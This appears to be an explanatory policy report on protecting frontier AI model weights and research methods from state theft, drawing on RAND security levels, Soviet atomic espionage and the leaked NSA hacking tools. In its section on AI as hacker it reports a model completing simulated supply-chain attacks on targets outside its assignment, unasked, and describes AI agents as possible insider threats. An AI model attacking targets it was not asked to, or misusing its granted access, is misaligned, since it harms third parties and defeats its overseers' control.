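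xAI and Meta have promised less. In August 2025 xAI said that its security should prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models, which leaves out states altogether. Meta's framework of February 2025 offers protection against hacking for its most dangerous models "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". This sets no minimum, because Meta would decide what is practicable.

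In her talk of 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 on RAND's scale and moving towards a solid SL3. She thought a few advanced ones might have begun some SL4 work and that some companies were much lower. She said that this was her own estimate and that the companies did not publish the information. The estimate is now well over a year old, and Thiergart co-leads a group that promotes SL5, which gave her unusual contact with company security teams but also a reason to stress how much remained to be done.

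Outsiders have published very little that would test her estimate or the companies' statements. No independent organisation seems to have published an assessment that gives any of the five companies a level on RAND's scale. Anthropic's first risk report under its new policy describes its notable security controls. Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, has been able to request an outside review of such reports since April 2026. Such a review is useful, but it is a weaker test than hiring skilled attackers to try to take the weights.

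Anybody who could read OpenAI's code could also see technical details of many of its projects, according to employees cited by The Indian Express. The company has been trying to improve its security. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, the executive in charge of that effort, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of the sources. Constantin writes that OpenAI has also reportedly hired from the CIA. This fits RAND's recommendation that a company aiming for SL4 have security staff with experience of intelligence agencies, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has reached SL4.

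### Progress towards SL5 and what it would cost

Thiergart and Phil Reiner lead the SL5 Task Force. In May 2025 it had about 40 members from across the industry and wanted American AI companies to have the option of SL5 within three years, by about the middle of 2028. That is a year earlier than RAND's example of five years would suggest. Thiergart thought even this was too slow. She wanted the work done within one or two years and said the field was already about three years late.

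According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short guide by multipliercg for people who want to work on the problem, the task force has since begun research and built prototypes to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt. Another organisation, Intelligence Security Lab, is developing highly secure computer clusters. Neither effort appears to have produced a working SL5 system that serves customers.

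RAND's requirements show why companies might hesitate. At SL4, preventing leaks takes priority over the organisation's other goals. At SL5, an engineer may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a fault that has stopped an important system. The company must also make its own software and hardware or get them from an extremely reliable source. AI developers normally rely on shared code and on chips from a few suppliers, so this would change their daily work.

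Security staff would also have to restrict who can know what. Thiergart said that separating information as strictly as secret American government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that government security clearances take too long. Many of the companies' technical staff are not American citizens, and she thought some would be impossible to replace. A company could put engineers and data centres together on guarded sites in the desert, but few engineers want to move there. She suggested that governments offer incentives, such as cheaper electricity for companies that reach a given level of security.

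Thiergart listed as an open question whether a model protected at SL5 could still answer users. If it could not, a developer would have to choose between protecting its best model from the strongest states and selling access to it.

Competition makes this choice harder. Will DePue, who resigned as an OpenAI researcher in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against America's greatest adversaries. multipliercg reports that the companies' security teams want better protection but try not to slow development. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Nobody seems to have measured these harms, so claims that SL5 would ruin a company, or that a company could withstand it, are guesses.

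### AI as a hacker and as a defender

RAND classifies operations by the number of skilled people they need, and in 2024 that was a reasonable guide to what they could achieve. AI agents that can hack may let one person do work that used to take a team. An attacker with an OC2 budget might then do some of what RAND expected only from OC3.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found signs of this. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so the Institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a company with good security.

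In September the Institute published results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested without OpenAI's safeguards against hacking. The Institute was looking for supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through a supplier's products. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

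RAND's experts had given amateurs at most a 20% chance of compromising a company through its suppliers' software, and states more than 80%. The two sets of percentages aren't comparable, because the Institute used a simulation and RAND estimated success in the real world. Still, the results suggest that methods once limited to well-organised attackers may spread to weaker ones. They are less informative about the strongest states, which could already use most of RAND's 38 methods and may gain mainly in speed and in the number of targets they can attack at once.

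Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. They can search their own source code for flaws before anyone else does and fix what they find. Thiergart mentioned that somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. Reporting and fixing such a flaw stops every attacker who was secretly relying on it from using it. A company that develops the best hacking model can also use it on its own systems before offering it to anyone else.

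These advantages depend on quick repairs. Finding a thousand flaws helps an attacker immediately, but helps a defender only after engineers have written the fixes, tested them and installed them on every machine. Companies also use AI to write a lot of new code, which Gekker and colleagues warn may spread vulnerable software faster.

Better software would not help much against bribery, extortion or a spy who applies for a job. The experts gave the strongest states their highest rating for all three. AI may therefore help a well-run company more against criminal hackers, who rely heavily on flawed software, than against a state that can also recruit the company's staff.

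AI models may also become insider threats. Companies increasingly let AI agents write code and run experiments inside their networks, and Thiergart argued that security teams should treat these agents as a new kind of insider. An agent that misbehaved, or that an outsider had tricked, could misuse whatever access the company had given it. RAND's insider category covers employees, and there was little experience with AI agents to draw on in 2024.

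### Why research know-how is harder to protect

Even if the weights were secure, a state might still want to steal the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's earlier framework to these techniques and knowledge.

Knowledge of efficient training methods can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, researchers improved these methods enough to halve the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using methods two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing power to match that performance. Much of this progress came from published work, so a rival that stole one company's secrets would save less than this.

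A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but its researchers' methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and their own memories. The important idea in a method may take up only a few lines of code. A 1-megabit-per-second connection would take 93 days to send a terabyte of weights, but less than a tenth of a second to send a 10-kilobyte description of the idea. Someone could also memorise the idea and explain it in person, which no limit on a network would prevent.

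Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain this knowledge, while RAND lists 38 ways to obtain weights. Their participants thought that attacks through people were highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. The knowledge can also leak without a spy, when an employee says too much at a conference or to a friend.

The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people know a complete method. The two lowest levels require little more than normal good practice, and at the third a company formally labels its secrets and watches for insider threats. The top two levels could require shielded rooms, government-style checks on staff, and limits on researchers' travel and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting methods to reduce productivity more than protecting weights does, because researchers need to discuss methods far more often than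 they need to handle the weights file.

A company can protect its weights and its methods at different levels. It might aim for SL4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thinks spies are more interested in the weights. But if the weights became very hard to steal while researchers still discussed their methods freely, a patient intelligence service would have good reason to go after the methods instead by recruiting a researcher.

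## What earlier stolen technologies show

No public case shows what a state does after stealing the weights of a leading AI model, but two older thefts provide some evidence. In the 1940s Soviet spies obtained the design of the American atomic bomb. In the 2010s hackers linked to China obtained tools that experts attribute to the US National Security Agency (NSA), and somebody else later put many of the agency's tools online. Historians and security firms have worked out much of what happened next.

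### What the atomic spies passed on

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and refugee in Britain, worked on the American bomb project in New York, then moved in August 1944 to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. In early 1950 he confessed that he had spied for the Soviet Union since 1942, according to *Klaus Fuchs*, an account by MI5, the British security service.

Fuchs's most valuable secret was the design of the plutonium bomb. A uranium bomb can work by firing one piece of uranium into another. Plutonium from a reactor gives off stray neutrons that would start the reaction before the pieces had come together, so Los Alamos surrounded a plutonium core with explosives that squeezed it from all sides at once. In Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that Soviet physicists did not know about the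 stray neutrons because they had no plutonium to test. Fuchs told them about both the problem and the design that solved it.

David Greenglass, an army machinist, also passed on sketches of the moulds for the explosives, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for the US Congress. The study explains how Fuchs saved the Soviet Union from some expensive mistakes. The United States had built three plants that enriched uranium by three different methods, and Fuchs knew the theory behind the one that turned out best.

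Soviet officials were slow to use the atomic bomb research their spies obtained. A British report that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but the German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Soviet scientists later checked the spies' data so laboriously that the historian Michael Gordin considers it an open question whether the data saved them any time. Someone who stole a model's weights could check them much faster by running the model.

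### How much time the spying saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Klaus Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to a newspaper report headlined *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs and three others had saved it 18 months or more. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had worked on the bomb, thought the saving was one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years. David Holloway gives the longest estimate. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, he judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies, which implies a saving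 of roughly two to three years.

Many of the people who argued about how much spying helped the Soviet bomb project had a stake in the answer. In the 1990s former Soviet intelligence officers claimed much of the credit for the bomb. Yuli Khariton, who had led its design, rejected their claim in *The Khariton version*, an article he wrote with Yuri Smirnov. American officials, surprised by the Soviet test, could blame spies for it. But Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, had written privately that the intelligence let his team skip many laborious stages of the work, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Dean and Flerov gave similar estimates despite their opposite interests, so one to two years saved seems a reasonable middle estimate.

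On 20 August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its first one almost exactly four years later. If spying saved one to two years, the programme would otherwise have taken five to six, so spying shortened it by 20% to 33%.

The spies' contribution to the Soviet bomb is hard to separate from other help. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) also lists German scientists, information that the United States published after the war, and the knowledge, public since Hiroshima, that an atomic bomb would work.

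### What the Soviet Union still had to build

The spies could not supply uranium, reactors or a workforce. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that by 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, including about 200,000 in Eastern Europe who mostly mined uranium. Kurchatov's first target date was 1947. Problems then closed the first plutonium reactor for a year, and the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, even though Fuchs had passed on the theory of how to make it.

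Uranium was the worst shortage. Steury writes that the United States had a near-monopoly of ore containing at least 50% uranium, while some Soviet ore contained only 1 to 2%. Soviet workers might therefore have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of ore, instead of two, to get a tonne of uranium. Soviet scientists found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that it saved a year on their first experimental reactor. The more cautious estimates are that spying saved about as much time on the whole bomb, although saving a year on the reactor may not have brought the bomb forward by a year.

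The shortage was real, but American officials overestimated how long it would delay a Soviet bomb. In May 1945 an executive of the chemical company DuPont told General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, that the Soviet Union would lack the people to build or run an effective uranium separation plant (War on the Rocks). The United States and Britain bought up foreign ore, and Western countries restricted exports of equipment. On 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

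A report from a chemical works in Bitterfeld, East Germany, should have worried the CIA. A source there said the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tonnes a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. The United States made only 3 to 5 tonnes of calcium a year. Steury explains that the monthly shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tonnes of uranium metal, but the analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union did not have that much ore. Anyone who now estimates a country's computing power from its known chip purchases could underestimate it in the same way.

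### Whether the theft made secrecy useless

The same secrecy that failed against the Soviet Union seems to have held against Germany. The British report of 1941 went openly to Washington and secretly to Moscow, but Germany never got it. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist on the subject, was still unsure in August 1945 how much material a bomb needed. Secrecy may not have mattered much, though, because Germany had decided against a large programme. When the armaments minister asked Heisenberg what he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum.

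The theft also didn't spread the bomb widely. The Soviet Union had good reason to guard what it had stolen, and by the end of 1964 only three more countries had tested a bomb. Britain had taken part in the American project, China had received Soviet help, and France had worked largely on its own. The cost of reactors and enrichment plants probably held other countries back more than the lack of a design. No country could have kept the basic physics secret. Before the German invasion in 1941, Soviet physicists had used a published British paper to calculate that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of material.

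After the theft, the United States could no longer keep the plutonium design secret from the Soviet Union, but it still had reason to keep it from governments that had no spies at Los Alamos.

### The NSA's hacking tools

Equation Group is security firms' name for a hacking team they link to the NSA. At least two Chinese-linked groups obtained some of its tools before those tools became public.

The hacking group APT31 copied a tool called EpMe in 2014. EpMe used a flaw in Windows to give an intruder full control of a computer. According to Check Point's *Jian*, the group used its copy from at least 2015 until Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017. The security team of Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, had reported the flaw to Microsoft, so the group may have used an American tool against an American target.

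Symantec's *Buckeye* describes the other group, known as Buckeye. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* notes that researchers have linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security. On 31 March 2016, Buckeye used a version of DoublePulsar, a tool that maintains secret access to a computer, against a target in Hong Kong. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Buckeye installed DoublePulsar using its own program, which exploited two flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about. It never used the Equation Group's software for managing the tools, which suggests that it had obtained only a few of them.

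Both groups may have obtained the tools without breaking into the NSA. Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt them from network traffic it captured during an Equation Group attack, and Check Point considers something similar possible for APT31.

In August 2016 people calling themselves the Shadow Brokers began to publish Equation Group files. In *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014*, Schneier (2021) thinks they probably had ties to the Russian government. Their largest release came on 14 April 2017, a date given in a memo by CERT-EU (2019), the cyber security team of the EU's institutions. The release included DoublePulsar and EternalBlue, which let an attacker take over a Windows computer across a network without anyone clicking on anything.

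| Date | Event | Days since Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2016 | Buckeye's first known use of DoublePulsar | – |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft fixes the flaws behind EternalBlue and related tools | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish the tools | 31 |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry | 59 |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya | 105 |

WannaCry locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. NotPetya looked similar but permanently destroyed data. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from these attacks in the billions of dollars. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

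Before the release, Buckeye is known to have targeted only a handful of organisations, and it seems to have wanted information. Spies avoid attention, which explains some of the difference in harm before and after the release, and Symantec may have missed other victims. Even so, publication seems to have mattered a great deal. China's possession of some tools did not give North Korea access to them, and no public evidence suggests that North Korea had EternalBlue before the Shadow Brokers released it.

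Microsoft fixed the flaws a month before the release, so somebody had probably warned it. The NSA is the most likely source, because it could have worked out from the earlier releases which tools it had lost. Anyone who installed the update promptly was safe from WannaCry's method of spreading. Without the warning, Microsoft might have had only the 28 days between the release and WannaCry to write a fix and get it installed.

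Many people remained unprotected despite the warning, because they had not installed the update or used old versions of Windows for which Microsoft offered no free fix until WannaCry struck. NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords, so one machine without the update could endanger updated ones on the same network. The warning came about a year after Buckeye had started using one of the flaws, and an owner cannot warn anyone about a theft it doesn't know about.

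### How far model weights resemble either

| | Bomb design | Hacking tools | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief gets | Instructions | Working software | A trained model |
| What the thief still needs | Uranium, reactors and a huge workforce | Ordinary computers and some skill | Specialised processors, and more of them for heavier use |
| What reduces the value of the theft | Failure to obtain the materials | A fix that users install | Better models, and defences against what the model can do |

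Weights are more like the hacking tools than the bomb, because a thief can use the copied file as it is, so the bomb comparison probably understates what a thief would gain. Most of the American bomb project's money went into producing uranium and plutonium, which Fuchs could not send to Moscow, whereas a thief who takes weights gets the product of the expensive step. The 20 to 33% that spies may have saved the Soviet Union is a better guide to the theft of research methods, such as the chip and software documents that Linwei Ding took from Google, because the thief still has to build everything.

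Running a large model for millions of users takes data centres full of chips, so a shortage of chips could limit how widely a state used a stolen model, much as a shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet atomic bomb project. This limit would be weaker, because a state could make some use of a model with a single rack of processors, whereas the Soviet Union needed a working reactor and a great deal of ore for even one bomb.

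The hacking tools were easier to steal than model weights should be. Each time the NSA used a tool, it risked leaving a copy on someone else's network. Users of a closed model receive only its answers, and its weights are much larger than a hacking tool. Two Chinese-linked groups obtained such tools easily, but this is poor evidence that they could obtain weights as easily.

Microsoft's patch made EternalBlue useless on any machine that installed it, but no update would disable a stolen model. If the stolen model could find software flaws, a developer that knew about the theft could use its own copy to find and report the same flaws. That would do little if the model helped someone design a weapon, because there may be no quick way to defend against the weapon.

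### How two famous cases could mislead

Thefts become famous when they have large effects, so these two probably achieved more than a typical theft does. Fuchs also passed on ideas about the hydrogen bomb. According to a 1990 article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, dismissed the popular belief that these ideas were useful. American scientists found a workable design only in 1951, five years after Fuchs left Los Alamos.

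The thieves in both cases were also unusually capable. The Soviet Union had excellent nuclear physicists before it had any stolen designs, and Buckeye could find an unknown flaw in Windows by itself. A poorer or less skilled country might have gained much less from the same secrets. Skill matters less with stolen weights, since running a model takes much less expertise than building a reactor.

Stolen nuclear technology can also spread beyond the country that first obtains it, a risk that readers might miss if they looked only at the Soviet case. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and he later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

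Thefts that nobody has discovered are missing from these cases, and discovery can take a long time. In 2019, Symantec described Buckeye's use of the tools, which had begun three years earlier. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) revealed the origin of APT31's copy about seven years after the group made it. Oscar Seborer, a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos, stayed hidden for 70 years (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project*, 2019). GPT-4 came out only in March 2023, so if a state had stolen it that year and used it quietly, the public might well not know yet.

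## Whether the prospect of state theft makes access restrictions pointless

A government that steals a model's weights can run the model without anyone's permission, and some people conclude that there is then no point in keeping it from everybody else. Their argument has four premises:

1. A determined state can take the weights of a closed model.
2. It will take them.
3. The weights give it roughly the developer's capability.
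4. Once it has them, restrictions on access no longer achieve their purpose.

People who write about AI policy accept different parts of this argument and draw opposite conclusions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about espionage, accepts most of it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he writes that America's spending and talent won't matter if China can copy the finished model's weights. He concludes that AI companies must guard their weights and methods far better, with the government's help.

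In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that companies can stop a superpower from stealing their models, but they still want to keep dangerous models from terrorists. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose most restrictions, though theft is a small part of their case. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models has already spread too widely to contain.

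### Whether a state can take the weights

The evidence for this premise is strong if "determined" means that a very capable state makes the theft a top priority. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from such an operation. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought China would probably succeed even if the companies first ran a crash security programme. The expert thought getting the chance of theft below 10% would more or less require a government project.

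Hendrycks and colleagues write that at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, so dismissing them would send valuable skills abroad. Extra money would not solve this problem. They would settle for defences that stop well-funded terrorists and employees who want to release the weights on principle.

But few states can mount such an operation, and the ones that can also have other targets. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a company's level of security matters even if it can't stop the strongest attackers. A company that keeps out every state except China has still kept its model from Russia, Iran and North Korea.

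Aschenbrenner himself warned against fatalism. In 2024 he thought that China's leaders had not yet grasped how important AI would become and so were not spying as hard as they could. On that view, companies only had to improve their security faster than China stepped up its spying. He also pointed to trading firms that keep valuable secrets even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. This comparison offers limited reassurance because those firms mostly have to worry about competitors rather than intelligence services.

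### Whether a state would bother to steal them

The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, says he assumes that China already downloads all of the American AI companies' research and code every night. The public record neither confirms this nor rules it out.

A state that wants a good model has cheaper ways to get one than stealing it. It can download the best open-weight models for free. It can hire people who know how closed models work, and Aschenbrenner imagines a Chinese laboratory offering one such engineer $100 million. Its companies can also distil American models. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) describes distillation as a cheap way to improve weaker models and doubts that the American government's plan to stop it will worry Chinese developers much.

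In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI warned that distillation was the core of Chinese AI companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its own models to reason.

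However, nobody can distil a model that they can't use. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. A state that wanted the model's hacking skills had to steal the weights, gain access through an approved user or wait for somebody to build an equivalent. Withholding a model therefore protects it from most distillation but increases the incentive to steal its weights.

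Stolen weights also suit some purposes better than distillation does. An intelligence service planning a cyberattack would not want to send the details to an American company's servers, because staff might read them and the model might refuse to help. A ministry that wants AI for schools or factories doesn't have these worries and could use an open-weight model.

Fear of retaliation might deter a state from stealing weights. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to deter one another from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. On a ladder of hostile acts, they place stealing weights alongside secretly spoiling a training run, one step above spying on a developer's staff. A government that took this ranking seriously would have a reason to stop at spying. But the threat of retaliation is weak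 if the victim never notices the theft or can't tell who did it.

### What the thief would have

Aschenbrenner compares the theft of an advanced model's weights to Nazi Germany getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison is fair for the quality of any single answer, since the stolen copy is as capable as the original, but less fair for the amount of work the thief can get done, which depends on chips. If the developer can run a million copies at once and the thief can run 20,000, the thief gets 2% as much work done. That might be enough to find flaws in one country's power grid, but far too little to serve a whole economy.

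For this reason, restrictions on chips still matter after a theft. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how many AI chips it has as well as how good its models are. Aschenbrenner estimated that American export controls had perhaps tripled the cost of computing power for Chinese laboratories. He also thought China might eventually build more data centres than the United States, which would weaken this limit.

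Stolen weights also go out of date. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China reported that an American developer had found in September that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. This was five months after Mythos Preview was judged too dangerous to release, so anyone who had stolen it in the spring would have had about five months before the public could download a model comparable for this purpose. The developer, which the committees' summary does not name, competes with Zhipu, but the American standards institute NIST also called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far.

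The thief doesn't receive the developer's later versions either. But an intruder who still has access can steal the next model too, so this protection depends on someone discovering the break-in.

However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. A thief can also train the model further and use it to generate unlimited training examples for another model, with no account for the developer to ban.

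Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that GPT-4's weights would not help China much without the methods behind them. He feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. China could run many copies of it to design better models, and any American lead might vanish. On his account, the premise that weights give a thief roughly the developer's capability was mostly false for GPT-4 but becomes truer as models do more of the research.

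Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a company could make stolen weights less useful by announcing that it had planted hidden weaknesses in its models, whether or not it had. A thief would then have to test a stolen model carefully before trusting it with anything important, and might never be sure of it.

### Whom the restrictions are meant to stop

Restrictions have at least four purposes, not one as the last premise implies, and a theft affects each differently. The effects depend largely on whether the state keeps the weights secret or publishes them.

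| Purpose of the restriction | If the state keeps the weights | If the state publishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Denying a capability to criminals and terrorists | Still works | Fails |
| Delaying a rival state | Fails against the thief, works against others | Fails |
| Keeping safeguards and monitoring attached | Works for everyone except the thief | Fails for anyone who runs a copy |
| Protecting the developer's revenue | Mostly works, unless the thief sells a competing service | Partly fails |

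Hendrycks and colleagues base their argument on the difference between the last two columns. They write that publishing the weights of a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction "may pose a far greater threat" than their theft by a rival superpower. Terrorists are far more likely than states to make biological weapons, and publication would give them the model permanently. It would also end any supervision, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns.

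A state that has stolen a model has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Washington worked with Moscow and Beijing to limit weapons of mass destruction because doing so made Americans safer, and they hope that China will likewise guard AI chips for its own safety.

Aschenbrenner is less hopeful. He expects weapons invented with the help of stolen AI to spread to dozens of rogue states, and he notes that Russia, Iran and North Korea have capable hackers of their own. Earlier thefts support both views. The Soviet Union guarded the bomb design it had stolen, but the Shadow Brokers, who probably had ties to Russia, published the NSA's hacking tools.

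China's support for open-weight models is another reason to worry. The House committees report that its government has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". A Chinese company that received stolen weights could spread their capabilities without publishing them, by training one of its own open models on the stolen model's answers and releasing that model. The committees also describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial firms in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker did not need a stolen American model and reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Yet the committees mention reports that China has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which would keep them from criminals abroad for longer.

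Theft threatens revenue less than it threatens the other purposes of access restrictions. A business that wants a reliable service with support is unlikely to switch to a stolen model run by a foreign government. If the weights became public, many hobbyists and some companies would stop paying, but others would still want the developer's newest version.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation

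Narayanan and Kapoor would object to most restrictions even if nobody stole a model. They argue that many organisations share their complete code, data and training methods, that a state can easily afford to train a leading model, and that better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of training. Stopping the spread of capabilities would therefore need unprecedented international cooperation and increasingly harsh enforcement. They also think restrictions would leave society fragile, because if a government relies on keeping a capability secret and neglects other defences, a leak of the weights could do great damage all at once.

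In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say the best models are at most a few months ahead of those available to the public. They write that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations of how far anyone can control the spread of models.

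Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, that chips play the role of uranium, because few companies can make them and officials can count them, track them and inspect the places that hold them. Both sides are partly right. Chip controls can slow the making of new models, but they would hardly stop a criminal gang from running one copy of a downloaded model.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They question whether gaining a few months justifies the drawbacks. Those who argue that state theft makes restrictions pointless go further and claim that restrictions would not gain even those months.

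### How much delay survives a theft

A simple calculation can test whether the prospect of state theft makes access restrictions pointless. Suppose public models catch up with a closed model in L months. A state steals the weights at once with probability s, and if it does, it publishes them at once with probability q. Everyone else waits L months unless the state both steals and publishes the weights, which has probability sq and eliminates the wait. The expected wait is therefore L(1 − sq) months.

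With L = 4, s = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the chance of immediate publication is 10% and the expected delay is 3.6 months. The prospect of theft shortens the expected delay by 0.4 months, or about 12 days.

| Months until public models catch up (L) | Chance of theft (s) | Chance that the thief publishes (q) | Expected delay for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 3.2 months |
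| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 months |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 months |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 months |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9 months |

The delay vanishes only if theft and publication are both certain and immediate, or if public models have already caught up. Even if a state is certain to steal the weights, everyone else still has to wait if it keeps them to itself. Within this range of values, how fast public models catch up matters as much as what thieves do. Cutting L from four months to one shortens the delay far more than raising the chance of theft from 50% to 100%.

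If the state would otherwise have to wait for public models like everybody else, its own expected delay is L(1 − s), or only two months in the first example. So someone who mainly wants to hold back China should worry about theft much more than someone who mainly wants to hold back criminals.

The formula is too pessimistic in ignoring the time that theft and publication take. If they took two months in total, the expected delay in the first example would be 3.8 months instead of 3.6. But the formula is also too optimistic, because it counts only one state and several might try. If five states each had an independent 10% chance of stealing and publishing the weights, the expected delay would fall from 3.6 months to about 2.4.

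A thief might also improve public models without publishing the weights, as when a company trains an open model on a stolen one. Suppose that a theft that doesn't end in publication halves the wait to two months. The first example then has a 50% chance of a four-month wait, a 40% chance of two months and a 10% chance of none, for an average of 2.8 months. Unpublished theft would then shorten the average wait by more than outright publication does in the original example, and it would be harder to trace.

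The average delay of 3.6 months in the original example can also mislead, because the actual delay would be either four months (a 90% chance) or zero (a 10% chance). If hospitals need three months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, they have a 90% chance of getting enough time. If they need six months, they won't have enough time even if nobody steals the model.

### The American licensing rule of January 2025

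The American government has twice used export law to control advanced AI models. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open ones, so in terms of the calculation, it stopped applying to a model once L had run out.

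A licence requirement binds law-abiding companies but has no direct effect on spies. It could still have reduced the risk of theft by limiting the countries where companies kept copies of model weights and setting security conditions for some data centres abroad.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It objected that the rule would stifle innovation and harm relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a lower tier for buying chips. It did not argue that theft had made controls on weights useless.

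### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

The second attempt went much further. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including those Anthropic employed in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

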